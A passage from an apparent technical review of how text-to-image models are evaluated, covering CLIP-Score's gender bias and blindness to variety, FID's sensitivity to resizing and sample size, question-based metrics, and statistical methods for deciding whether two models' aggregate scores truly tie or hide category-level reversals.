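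| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Half men, half women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 0.800 (men) | 0.780 (women) | 0.790 |
| "a nurse" | 0.833 (women) | 0.772 (men) | 0.803 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.776 | 0.796 |

Model A's CLIP-Score is about 5% higher than model B's and 2.5% higher than a balanced model's. (Kuchlous and colleagues say the advantage over a balanced model is more than 5%, but their figures support that only for a reversed model such as B.) A reader who took the score as a measure of quality would conclude that model A follows prompts best, but model A differs from the others only in following the stereotype.

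The evidence is weak, because Kuchlous and colleagues picked the photographs by hand and don't say how many they used. They also call the values cosines, which would put them far above the range Hessel and colleagues saw. If the values already included the factor of 2.5, they would be in the usual range, and the percentages would still hold.

The same figures can also give two very different models the same average. Suppose one model draws only men and another draws only women, whatever the job. The first scores 0.020 higher than the second on doctor prompts and 0.061 lower on nurse prompts. With three doctor prompts for every nurse prompt, both models average 0.793, although they draw different genders for every prompt.

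In a larger study, *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar results for CLIP and several other networks that researchers use to score images. They took sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or sex and scored them against the names of occupations. Men tended to score higher for occupations that employ mostly men in the United States, and women for those that employ mostly women. The effect was weaker when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, so it may matter most for plain headshots. Men also outscored women in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but women did not outscore men in mostly male ones.

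The training captions are a likely source. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined the public captions used to train OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. Among 18,742 gendered captions containing the word "nurse", 69% were female and 31% male.

CLIP-Score can also fail to register a person's sex even when the text states it. Qiu and colleagues collected 92,049 photographs of men and women covering 179 professions, activities and objects. They paired each photograph with a correct caption and one that named the wrong sex, and checked how often CLIP-Score gave the correct one the higher score. For 55% of the concepts, its accuracy differed significantly between photographs of men and of women. They then compared a gender-biased and a debiased version of the same captioning program, and both had an average CLIP-Score of 66.2. On COCO photographs the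 scores were 76.3 and 76.2, while CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones, was 132 for the biased version and 147 for the debiased one.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for six newer captioning models. Changing the example captions shown to a model shifted its gender bias substantially, but average CLIP-Scores, which lay between 25 and 35, changed by at most 0.67.

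One can reduce CLIP's preference by comparing each image with both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. When Kuchlous and colleagues did this, the average stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. That makes the score a fairer measure of quality, but models A and B would then score nearly the same, which would again hide the difference in content.

### One good image, many times over

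CLIP-Score rates each image separately, so the average doesn't measure variety. Suppose a model generates 20 different images for a prompt, with scores between 28 and 32 and an average of 30. A second model that produces the same image 20 times gets the same average if that image scores 30, and a higher one if it scores 32. For any prompt, a model would get the highest possible average by repeating the best-scoring image.

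Abdel Magid and colleagues cite several studies in which models optimised for automatic scores of this kind produced the same high-scoring image from different random noise. FID would register such a collapse only if the pooled images also became much less varied.

Reversing the order of two steps brings variety into the calculation. Kuchlous and colleagues tried averaging the image embeddings first and then taking the cosine with the prompt. If every image embedding has length 1, the result is

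cos(c, average of v) = (average of cos(c, v)) / (length of the average of v).

The length in the denominator is 1 when all the embeddings are identical and shrinks as they spread out, so variety raises the score. But in their test, images of men still scored higher for "doctor" and images of women for "nurse", by about as much as with the ordinary score. The new score can also be high for a set of images whose average embedding points in the prompt's direction, even if no single image's embedding is close to the prompt's.

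### What CLIP's embeddings miss

Some errors hardly affect the score even when the prompt is explicit. Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, trace this partly to how CLIP represents an image. The network divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each, along with one for the whole picture, but it keeps only the whole-picture vector as the embedding. That vector has to represent everything in the picture, so a small detail, such as a misspelled sign in the background, can have little effect on it.

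CLIP was trained to pick an image's caption out of a batch, with probabilities that sum to 1, so one caption's probability could rise only if others fell. Lu and colleagues argue that this makes attributes compete even when they can occur together, such as a smile and a pair of glasses. Their own metric, covered in a later section, tries to fix both this problem and the previous one. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, also observed that CLIP-Scores stay within a narrow range and can be similar for opposite attributes.

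CLIP is also weak at word order. "A cube on a sphere" and "a sphere on a cube" contain the same words but describe different pictures. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe CLIP and similar networks in *DEPICT* as "bag-of-words matchers", which respond to the words in a prompt more than to their arrangement. They attribute this to training on coarse matching of images with captions, which seldom requires a network to identify who is doing what to whom.

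*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) measures how much such weaknesses matter for different kinds of prompt by comparing 12 automatic metrics with human ratings of 2,400 generated images in eight categories. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if a metric ranks the images as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| What the prompts test | CLIP-Score | Best of the 12 metrics |
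|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.535 | 0.734 |
| Actions and other non-spatial relations | 0.439 | 0.535 |
| Positions in two dimensions | 0.369 | 0.533 |
| Positions in three dimensions | 0.315 | 0.427 |
| Shape | 0.291 | 0.520 |
| Colour | 0.282 | 0.772 |
| Complex prompts | 0.276 | 0.638 |
| Counts | 0.223 | 0.526 |

CLIP-Score did not come first or second in any category. When comparing two models, its unevenness across categories matters as much as the low values. If one model produces better textures and the other more often generates the right number of objects, CLIP-Score is likely to reflect the first advantage more than the second. Its average therefore weights each category by CLIP's sensitivity to it as well as by its share of the prompts. Breaking the score down by category corrects only for the shares. The images came from older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, so the exact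 figures may not apply to current ones.

CLIP-Score is close to useless on prompts that require knowledge of the world. *KnowVis* (2026) had people check whether generated images got the relevant facts right in three broad fields. The correlations between their judgments and CLIP-Score ranged from −0.12 to 0.22, and the negative ones were in formal science.

### Asking questions about the image

Newer metrics use a vision-language model to answer questions about the image. TIFA turns the prompt into several questions with expected answers and counts how many the model answers as expected. DSG does this with yes-or-no questions arranged in a hierarchy, so a question about the colour of a shirt counts only if there is a shirt. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and takes the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score.

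The teams behind TIFA and DSG each reported that their metric beat CLIP-Score, but on their own test sets. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a shared test called T2IScoreScore, which has 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images arranged by their errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, some images lack the fruit, others show a blue shirt, and others have both errors. A good metric should give lower scores as errors accumulate (ordering) and clearly different scores to images with and without a particular error (separation).

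The hardest images contained errors that text-to-image models had made on their own. On these, CLIP-Score scored 69.3 out of 100 for ordering. The best alternative, DSG with OpenAI's GPT-4V answering the questions, scored 73.0 but needed roughly a million times as much computation. CLIP-Score had the best separation, at 90.3, while no version of TIFA or DSG exceeded 80.5. Over all 165 prompts, DSG with GPT-4V led CLIP-Score by more in ordering, 79.6 to 71.4.

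Saxon and colleagues point out that their ordering measure penalises CLIP-Score because it almost never gives two images the same score, even when they have the same number of errors. Their separation measure favours CLIP-Score for the same reason. Only about three images share an error level on average, and two levels with one image each count as fully separated whenever the scores differ at all, even if the image with more errors scores higher. The separation result is therefore weaker evidence for CLIP-Score than it appears.

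Later tests favour the question-based metrics more clearly, largely because vision-language models have improved. Ramos and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings on three collections of images. These are the rank correlations:

| Metric | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Score | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| VQAScore with its original 2024 network | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
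| VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

DEPICT combines a question about the whole prompt with questions about its details. Some earlier metrics counted only "yes" as a correct answer, so they penalised a correct image of "a street without cars" because the answer to "Are there cars?" is "no". DEPICT puts each question to a model once about the image and once about the text, and rewards agreement between the answers. On a test of negated descriptions, this method was right 88% of the time, compared with 19% for a metric that counted only "yes" as correct.

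Saxon and colleagues ranked images for the same prompt, while Ramos and colleagues correlated scores across many prompts, so these results don't directly overturn Saxon's. Correlation across prompts also falls if a metric gives some wordings higher scores than others regardless of the image, an error that largely cancels when two models are compared on the same prompts. Even so, the gap in the table is wide, and Kasaei and colleagues also found that CLIP-Score did worse. A current question-based metric is the better choice for judging whether images match their prompts if enough computation is available, although even VQAScore's correlation with human labels was at most 0.25 on the prompts in *KnowVis*.

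A vision-language model can also grade an image directly. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that these grades agreed with human ratings of relevance to the prompt about as well as the human ratings agreed with each other. The agreement was weaker for visual defects such as unreadable text.

Question-based metrics take their questions from the prompt, so for "a doctor" they have no reason to check the doctor's sex, and more accurate answers don't change that. VQAScore was also among the metrics for which Abdel Magid and colleagues found higher scores for people who fit the stereotype of an occupation. Kasaei and colleagues note that scores from question-based metrics are often close to their maximum of 1. Two strong models can then tie simply because both score near the maximum.

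## Deciding whether two aggregate scores are really equal

Two published scores can match simply because the evaluators used different settings, and two equally good models can get different scores by chance. Before looking for differences between models with equal scores, one has to check that the scores are comparable and estimate how much they would change on a repeat evaluation.

### Settings to hold fixed

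| Setting | What to keep the same | Scores affected |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The list, the wording and the weight of each prompt | All three |
| Number of images | The total and the number per prompt | All three, but especially FID and Inception Score |
| Reference set | The real images | FID |
| Feature network | The network and its version | All three |
| Image processing | The resizing method and the file format | All three |
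| Guidance strength | The value, or the rule for choosing it | All three |

Keeping the prompts the same takes care because some systems rewrite a prompt before generating the image. In *Scalable Question-Centric Text-to-Image Evaluation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) switched this feature off so that all 13 models received the same text.

Image processing can change FID by more than the gap between two models. Images larger than 299 by 299 pixels must be shrunk before Inception can process them. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, shrank the same real photographs of faces with different software. The FID between two such copies should be zero, but it was about 4.3 when only one program smoothed the images properly before discarding pixels. For faces generated by StyleGAN2, FID was 2.98 when the real and generated images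 were both shrunk with the proper method, and 7.45 when the methods differed.

File format also affects FID. Real photographs saved as JPEGs at a common quality setting had an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, although the two looked the same. For a model trained on JPEG photographs of churches, lightly compressing the generated images improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48. Parmar and colleagues also found that the resizing method could change which of several models scored best.

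Guidance strength, or how hard the sampler pushes an image towards its prompt, is the hardest setting to match across models, because the same value can affect two models differently. The defaults for four models compared in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang and Wan, 2025) ranged from 4.5 to 7.5. When comparing two models, one can reasonably run both at their defaults, as most users would, or tune both by the same procedure. Tuning only one would bias the comparison.

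### How much FID varies by chance

FID still varies when all these settings are fixed, because training and generation both use random numbers. A seed is the number that determines which random numbers a program draws. Dufour and colleagues trained SiT-B/2, a network that works much like a diffusion model, 25 times with different seeds. They then generated 10 sets of 50,000 images from each trained network with different sampling seeds, which gave 250 FID values.

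The mean FID was 34.74, and the values ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Most of this variation came from training. The standard deviation between the 25 networks' average FIDs was 0.44, compared with 0.14 between sets of images from the same network, a ratio of 3.2. You therefore learn little about what a second training run would have produced by generating more images from one network.

The training seed affects the network's initial weights, the order of the training images and the noise that training adds to them. Varying only the noise produced 77% of the spread between networks that varying all three produced. Varying only the initial weights produced 67%, and varying only the order produced 51%. Larger networks and longer training didn't eliminate the spread. Across 76 combinations of network size and training length, the standard deviation between training runs ranged from 0.7% to 2.1%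 of the mean FID, with a median of 1.3%.

Dufour and colleagues recommend treating any gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive, but a larger gap isn't necessarily conclusive. If single training runs have a standard deviation of 1.3%, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8%, and two standard deviations are about 3.7%. This agrees with a stricter rule elsewhere in the paper, that gains smaller than 3–4% should be reported only after several training runs.

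These thresholds apply to claims that one way of training is better than another. Someone choosing between two finished models only has to account for noise from the random numbers used in generation. For SiT-B/2 that noise was about 0.4% of FID, so a gap of 1.1% would already be two standard deviations. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) measured each of five GANs 50 times and found noise of 0.4% to 1%.

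Two models that tie without guidance may not tie with it. When Dufour and colleagues tuned guidance separately for each network and sampling seed, the mean FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the spread between training runs fell from 1.26% to 0.67% of the mean. The rankings of the 25 networks with and without guidance had a correlation of only 0.73, and eight networks moved by at least five places.

SiT takes an ImageNet class as its input, not a text prompt, and Dufour and colleagues warn that text-to-image models may have a different level of noise. Generating the whole set several times with the models being compared is a better way to measure their noise. *TextCanvasBench* (2026) reports three such runs for a test of how accurately text-to-image models draw long passages of writing. Z-Image beat its faster version, Z-Image-Turbo, by 1.09, 1.01 and 0.88 points. But Qwen-Image's score ranged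 from 78.07 to 80.27, and its ranking relative to Boogu Turbo changed between runs. A one-point lead can therefore be consistent for one pair of models and within the noise for another.

### Why small samples inflate FID

Besides varying from run to run, FID is too high on average when the sample is finite. Chong and Forsyth show that, for N generated images,

average measured FID ≈ true FID + K/N,

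where K depends on the model. The first term of FID, the squared distance between the two means, shows how this happens. The mean of N generated embeddings misses the model's true mean μ_g by a random amount. These errors point in all directions, but squaring makes them positive, so they don't cancel:

average measured ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² = true ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_g)/N.

Since Tr(Σ_g) is the total variance, this part of the bias is larger for a model that generates more varied images. Errors in the estimated covariance also add bias.

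Comparing two sets of real images shows the size of the sample-size bias, because their true distance is zero. On CIFAR-10, Chen got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. Multiplying each FID by the number of images per set gives about 49,000 and 50,000, so the bias was almost exactly inversely proportional to the number of images.

Using the same number of images for both models doesn't remove the bias, because K differs between models. If two models have the same true FID but K is 48,000 for one and 52,000 for the other, the second model's score will be worse by 0.08 with 50,000 images and by 1.6 with 2,500. Chong and Forsyth found this effect in two separately trained GANs with the same architecture. One had the better FID at one sample size, they tied at another, and the order reversed at a third.

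Small samples make FID too high and the Inception Score too low. One can reduce this bias by computing the score for several sample sizes N, plotting the results against 1/N and extending the line to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images.

A prompt category with a few hundred images is too small for FID. Inception's embedding space has 2,048 dimensions, but 300 embeddings can vary in at most 299 independent directions, so the estimated covariance has no variance in most directions for any model. The FID of 58.6 for Chen's held-out photographs came from such a small sample, and even 2,500 real photographs scored 19.5 in a separate test. A gap of several points between two models on a category this small could arise entirely because FID's small-sample bias differs between them, and the model with more varied images could get the worse score.

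Extending the line to infinite N is unlikely to give a reliable score for such a category, since the formula is an approximation for large N. A permutation test such as the one in ZID can check whether two small sets differ by more than chance. But a score that rates each image separately is more practical for comparing categories, because its average has no bias that depends on the sample size.

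### How many images a category needs

CLIP-Score is such a score, but its average still varies by chance. If single images' scores have a standard deviation s, and each model generates n images, the standard error of the gap between their averages is

s · √(2/n).

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the gap. If s is 3 points on the scale where w = 100, a gap of 0.42 points reaches two standard errors when n is about 410 images per model.

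Even with 410 images, a test would detect a true gap of 0.42 only about half the time, because the measured gap would fall below the threshold as often as above it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a gap with a chosen probability, usually 80%. The table applies this formula with the same assumed standard deviation. The third column uses the usual 5% significance level for one test, and the fourth uses a stricter level for testing 20 categories.

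| True gap | Images per model for two standard errors | For an 80% chance of detection | The same, with 20 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 410 | 800 | 1,520 |
| 1 | 72 | 141 | 269 |
| 2 | 18 | 35 | 67 |

The figures in the last column are per category, so detecting a gap of 0.42 in any of 20 categories would take about 30,000 images from each model.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the numbers in the table. Some prompts get high scores from almost any model and others get low ones, but this variation cancels when we subtract one model's score from the other's on each prompt. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, all the numbers halve. Zhang and Wan used paired tests to compare the average scores of four models on 1,000 COCO captions. Stable Diffusion XL had a CLIP-Score of 25.93 and PixArt-Sigma had 25.78, and the gap of 0.15 was statistically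 significant. Without pairing, the gap would have been only 1.1 standard errors under the assumption used here.

Their results also include a near tie. PixArt-Sigma's lead over Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 0.02, 0.13 and −0.01 across three seeds. Zhang and Wan see such changes of order as a reason to distrust CLIP-Score, but any score will sometimes rank two models differently from run to run if their true averages are almost equal.

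A model can have a significantly higher average score without being better on most prompts. PixArt-Sigma's average VQAScore was significantly higher than Stable Diffusion XL's (87.16 against 86.01), but it scored higher on only 49% of the prompts, while Stable Diffusion XL scored higher on 50%. PixArt-Sigma's higher average must have come from larger margins on the prompts where it did better. Comparing the averages with the share of prompts on which each model scored higher is a simple first check for a prompt-dependent difference.

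### Several images for each prompt

The gap between two models depends on which prompts the evaluator chose and which images the models happened to generate. With n prompts and k images per prompt from each model, Miller's formula for the variance of the average gap becomes

(ω² + 2σ²/k) / n.

Here σ² is the variance in score between images for the same prompt, assumed equal for both models. ω² is the variance across prompts of the true gap, which is the gap we would find with unlimited images per prompt. Generating more images per prompt reduces only the second part, while adding prompts reduces both.

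*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when language models are compared on the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest significant gap was about 11 percentage points when scores were not paired by question, 8 when they were, and 2 to 4 when they were paired and averaged over many answers per question.

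Images generated from the same prompt also vary a lot from seed to seed. When Dai and colleagues measured how strongly each scene's images leaned towards a stereotype, the results from one seed had a correlation of only 0.62 with those from another. The average over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83, where 1 would mean no random error, and Dai and colleagues recommend using at least three.

Repeated images also make it possible to estimate ω², which measures prompt-dependent differences directly. If the average gap is zero but ω² is large, each model scores higher on some prompts. Separating ω² from σ² requires at least two images per prompt, so that one can estimate σ² from the variation between images for the same prompt and subtract its contribution. This works only for differences that affect the score.

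### Resampling the prompts

The paired bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a gap without assuming a particular standard deviation or correlation. For CLIP-Score it works as follows:

1. Average each model's scores over its images for each prompt.
2. Draw n prompts at random from the n in the set, allowing repeats.
3. Compute the gap between the two models on this draw, using the same prompts for both.
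4. Repeat the draw several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the 95% bootstrap interval for the gap between two scores excludes zero, the gap is significant at roughly the 5% level. Zhao and colleagues used bootstrapping to distinguish most pairs of their 13 models. To test a gap within one prompt category, one resamples only the prompts in that category.

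The draws have to keep related items together. Five images for one prompt, or five rewordings of one request, are not independent evidence of how a model handles prompts in general. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), a study of text-to-image models in several languages, draws whole scenarios and keeps all the images and ratings for each one together. Miller shows that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent made the standard error three times too small.

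Using the same random seeds as well as the same prompts can further reduce noise in the comparison when the two models are variants of one network. *Images Talk Back* (2026), for example, compares sampling methods on the same networks and starts each method from the same initial noise. For unrelated models, there is no reason to expect the same seed to produce related images.

### Testing many categories

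A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no difference. With 20 independent categories and two models that are equal on all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal) must be below 0.25% instead of 5%. The table above uses this rule. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives but can detect more differences. It sorts the categories by p-value and requires the smallest to be below 5%/20, the next below 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

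The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged categories to 5%, instead of limiting the chance of any false alarm. This suits a first search for categories that deserve a closer look, while Holm's method is better for a final claim about a particular category. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, including those the user might not report. Leaving out the categories that showed no difference would make the correction too weak.

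Both Holm's method and simple division can be stricter than necessary if the categories overlap, because the categories' errors then tend to occur together. The bootstrap can account for this. In each draw, one records the largest error in any category, measured in standard errors. The threshold for all categories is the value that only 5% of these largest errors exceed. *Whose Values Are Generated?* adjusts its intervals this way.

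### Mistaking a tie for sameness, or noise for a difference

A gap between two scores may lack significance only because there is too little data. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) repeated its comparisons after removing some of the subjects in its prompts. With the smallest prompt sets, the difference between Google's Imagen 3 and Imagen 2.5 was no longer significant, although the models' images had not changed. *MMGenBench* (2024), which ranks vision-language models, found that 57 of the 67 gaps between neighbours in its ranking had intervals that included zero, and notes that this doesn't make the models equivalent.

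Showing that two averages are practically equal requires deciding in advance how large a gap would matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits before testing. If a gap of half a point would matter, an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 for the difference supports a tie, but one from −1.2 to 1.4 is inconclusive. The paper also compares two samples from the same model to show how large a gap the procedure produces when there is no true difference. Even when the evidence supports a tie in the aggregate score, the models may differ on individual prompts, as models A and B do in the doctor and nurse example despite their equal FIDs.

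The opposite mistake is to split a tied comparison into many small categories and report the largest gap as a hidden difference. Suppose two identical models each generate 20 images in each of 20 categories, and CLIP-Score has the same assumed standard deviation of 3 points. The gap in each category then has a standard error of 0.95 points, and the largest of the 20 gaps will exceed 2 points about half the time. That gap may seem easy to explain, for instance because one model is supposed to be good at animals. A better check than a plausible explanation is to generate new images for new prompts in that category and test it alone. A real difference should reappear, though it will probably be somewhat smaller, because picking the largest gap favours categories where chance exaggerated it.

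## Breaking scores down by kind of prompt

When neither noise nor mismatched settings can explain a tie, the simplest way to look for a hidden difference is to score the two models separately on each kind of prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the categories, the score and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Give both models the same prompts, with several images per prompt.
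3. For each category, report both averages and the gap between them, with a confidence interval that allows for the number of categories.
4. Look for ranking reversals.

Showing that two models' ranking reverses requires a significant gap in each direction. If model A leads significantly on cars but the gap on dogs is not significant, the models may be equal on dogs. One can still compute a confidence interval for the car gap minus the dog gap. If that interval excludes zero, the difference between the models depends on the prompt, whether or not their ranking reverses.

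### Where the categories come from

Categories chosen in advance can miss a difference nobody expected. Choosing them after seeing the scores is worse, because they then tend to reflect differences that arose by chance.

The quickest way to form a category is by keyword, as Hu and colleagues did when they took COCO captions that contain a word such as "car" or "dog". *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from twelve skills, such as counting and rendering text, and divides them into 36 sub-skills. A language model wrote prompts for the sub-skills and the researchers checked them. Counting therefore includes "1 cat and 3 dogs" as well as "1 cat", so a model can't do well on it by handling only the easy cases.

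Another way to choose categories is to group the prompts people actually write. Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' outputs they prefer, clustered a large collection of its users' image prompts into seven categories of very uneven size. Photorealistic and cinematic images make up about 43% of the prompts, and 3D imaging and modelling about 10%.

Categories of unequal size are a particular problem for FID, because its small-sample bias depends on the number of images. *EvalGIM* (Hall, Mañas and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library from Meta that can break many scores down by group. To compare styles of prompt, Hall and colleagues cut four datasets to the same size, about 15,000 images each. FID also needs real images for every category, so it can't be used for most of the divisions in this section.

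### Cars and dogs

Hu and colleagues compared the CLIP-Scores of several older text-to-image models on pairs of categories. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher than PixArt-α on car prompts but lower on dog prompts. The table shows this reversal and two others, along with the mix of prompts at which the two models' average scores would be equal.

| Models | First model leads | Second model leads | Averages tie at |
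|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and PixArt-α | car, 36.10 to 35.68 | dog, 37.24 to 36.37 | 67% car |
| UniDiffuser and PixArt-α | train, 35.29 to 34.25 | baseball bat, 34.30 to 32.51 | 63% train |
| UniDiffuser and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | elephant, 36.67 to 35.08 | fire hydrant, 37.23 to 35.11 | 57% elephant |

Which model has the higher average score depends on the mix of car and dog prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 leads by 0.42 on cars and PixArt-α leads by 0.87 on dogs, so the averages tie when the share of car prompts is 0.87/(0.42 + 0.87), or about 67%. Both models then average about 36.19. With 80% car prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 wins by 0.16, and with 50%, PixArt-α wins by a little over 0.2.

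The gap on cars is small. If the standard deviation is 3 points, as assumed in the previous section, that gap would reach two standard errors only with about 410 images per model, while the gap on dogs would need about 95. The gaps in the other two pairs are larger, so they are less likely to be noise. Hu and colleagues present all three pairs as examples of reversals, so the table doesn't show how common reversals are.

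Their results for language models include much wider gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 92.3% of a set of Python functions correctly, compared with 86.5% for a second model, which the paper doesn't name consistently. But it translated only 48.8% of programs correctly from Java to C++, compared with 82.3% for the second model. In a test with 85% completion tasks and 15% translation tasks, both would have a pass rate of about 86%, which would hide the 33.5-point gap on translation.

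Prompts can also be grouped by difficulty. On Sudoku puzzles with more than 15 blank squares, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 70.8% and DeepSeek-Chat solved 50.4%. On easier puzzles, DeepSeek-Chat did better, solving 93.6% to o3-mini's 86.9%.

### GLM-Image and LongCat-Image

A single prompt may ask for three apples, a red bowl and a handwritten label, so there is no good way to assign one overall score for that prompt to a category. QC-T2I-Bench, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids this problem by assigning categories to questions about the image instead of to prompts. It has 6,573 prompts and about 94,500 questions in each of English and Chinese. Every question tests one of 21 capabilities, such as colour, material or spatial position. As in DSG, the evaluator skips the question about the bowl's colour if the bowl is missing from the image.

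Written text is scored separately because a yes-or-no question can fail to detect a misspelling. A vision-language model transcribes the text in the image, and the score falls as more character edits are needed to turn the transcript into the requested text.

To compute a total, Zhao and colleagues average the questions within each capability, then the capabilities within each of five groups, and finally the five groups. Two of the 13 models have nearly the same total in English:

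| Group | GLM-Image | LongCat-Image | LongCat-Image's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities other than text | 92.6 | 96.2 | +3.6 |
| Written text | 73.4 | 63.8 | −9.6 |
| Attributes | 88.9 | 91.6 | +2.7 |
| Relations | 82.9 | 84.7 | +1.8 |
| High-level semantics | 82.0 | 83.3 | +1.3 |
| Total | 83.94 | 83.91 | −0.03 |

LongCat-Image leads in four groups, but its deficit in written text cancels those leads almost exactly. The tie depends on the weights. Written text is one of 21 capabilities but makes up a fifth of the total because it has its own group. LongCat-Image would lead by about 1.8 points if all 21 capabilities counted equally, while GLM-Image would lead by about 3.6 if written text got half the total weight, as a poster designer might choose.

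The two models are also no longer tied in Chinese, where LongCat-Image's deficit in written text shrinks to 6.2 points and its total is higher, at 85.97 to GLM-Image's 84.88. These totals come from questions and transcriptions, not from FID or CLIP-Score, so the example illustrates how averaging any score can hide differences between kinds of prompt.

A low score on a category may only mean that its prompts are hard for every model, so a comparison has to look at the gap between models on each kind of prompt. Zhao and colleagues also grouped linked requirements by the number of capabilities they involve. On average, the models met every requirement in 80.7% of the groups with two capabilities, but in only 37.2% of those with seven or more. Much of this drop comes from having to meet more requirements at once, which would lower any model's score. If each requirement had an independent 90%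 chance of success, a model would meet two together 81% of the time and seven 48% of the time.

### Reversals in people's votes

Automatic scores can have weaknesses on particular categories of prompt, so it helps to check whether people's preferences also reverse. In the votes that Arena (2026) had collected by 9 April, Reve's top-ranked model had a rating of 1215 ± 11 on text rendering, and Microsoft AI's had 1180 ± 9. On photorealistic and cinematic prompts, Microsoft AI's top-ranked model had 1211 ± 8 and Reve's had 1170 ± 10. The intervals don't overlap in either category. If each company's top-ranked model was the same in both categories, this is a clear reversal.

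On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that voters would prefer Reve's image about 55% of the time for text and Microsoft AI's about 56% of the time for photorealism. Someone who made one picture with each model would hardly notice the difference. Google and OpenAI made the four models above them on the text list and the top four for photorealism.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the same question for language models, using 135,634 votes from Arena (then called LMArena) on 53 models. They clustered the prompts into 400 narrow topics, grouped these into 53 categories, and compared the ranking of the models in each category with the overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance and server administration, but only 0.70 for web design and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was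 in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

The largest deviation for a single model was in mathematics, where MiniMax-M1 ranked first, with 138 wins and 30 losses, despite ranking 19th overall. Some of the roughly 2,800 combinations of 53 models and 53 categories will stand out by chance. A strict correction for this would require a gap of about 4.3 standard errors, and MiniMax-M1's was more than 8.

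Such votes don't always measure ability in the named category. When one answer to a mathematics question was right and the other wrong, voters picked the right one only 74% of the time. Jung and colleagues found that the style of the explanation also influenced the choice. MiniMax-M1 ranked fourth by accuracy, so it was strong in mathematics but probably not quite as strong as its first place implies.

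The mix of prompts affects the overall ranking here too. About 30% of the prompts were about software development and related topics, and more than a thousand were simple greetings. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose categories, weight them and see how the ranking changes. Readers can do the same with any benchmark that publishes scores by category, using weights that match their own work.

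Some comparisons contain no reversal. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) tested 18 text-to-image models on five groups of capabilities, and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 came first in all five, a profile the paper calls rare. Changing the weights of the five groups would therefore not put any other model on that list ahead of GPT Image 2.

### Results that depend on how people rate the images

Wiles and colleagues tested whether a comparison between models survives a change of prompts or of rating method. They used about 1,000 prompts written for particular skills and about 1,000 drawn from existing datasets. Four models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, Muse and Imagen, generated an image for each prompt, and raters judged the images in four ways:

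- giving each image a rating from 1 to 5;
- marking each word of the prompt as matched or not;
- answering questions generated from the prompt;
- choosing the better of two images side by side.

In an earlier version of the study, Wiles and colleagues put the work at 2,675 hours for 40 raters.

Muse had the best average ratings on the skill prompts, and Stable Diffusion XL had the best on the prompts from existing datasets. Only Muse's lead was well supported, as it was significant under three of the four rating methods, while Stable Diffusion XL's was significant under only one.

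Changing the rating method could reverse a significant result. On the prompts from existing datasets, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.86 and Imagen 0.74 when raters marked individual words, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.76 and Imagen 0.84 when raters answered questions. Both differences were significant at the 0.1% level. Raters also gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 higher ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, but preferred Imagen in side-by-side comparisons.

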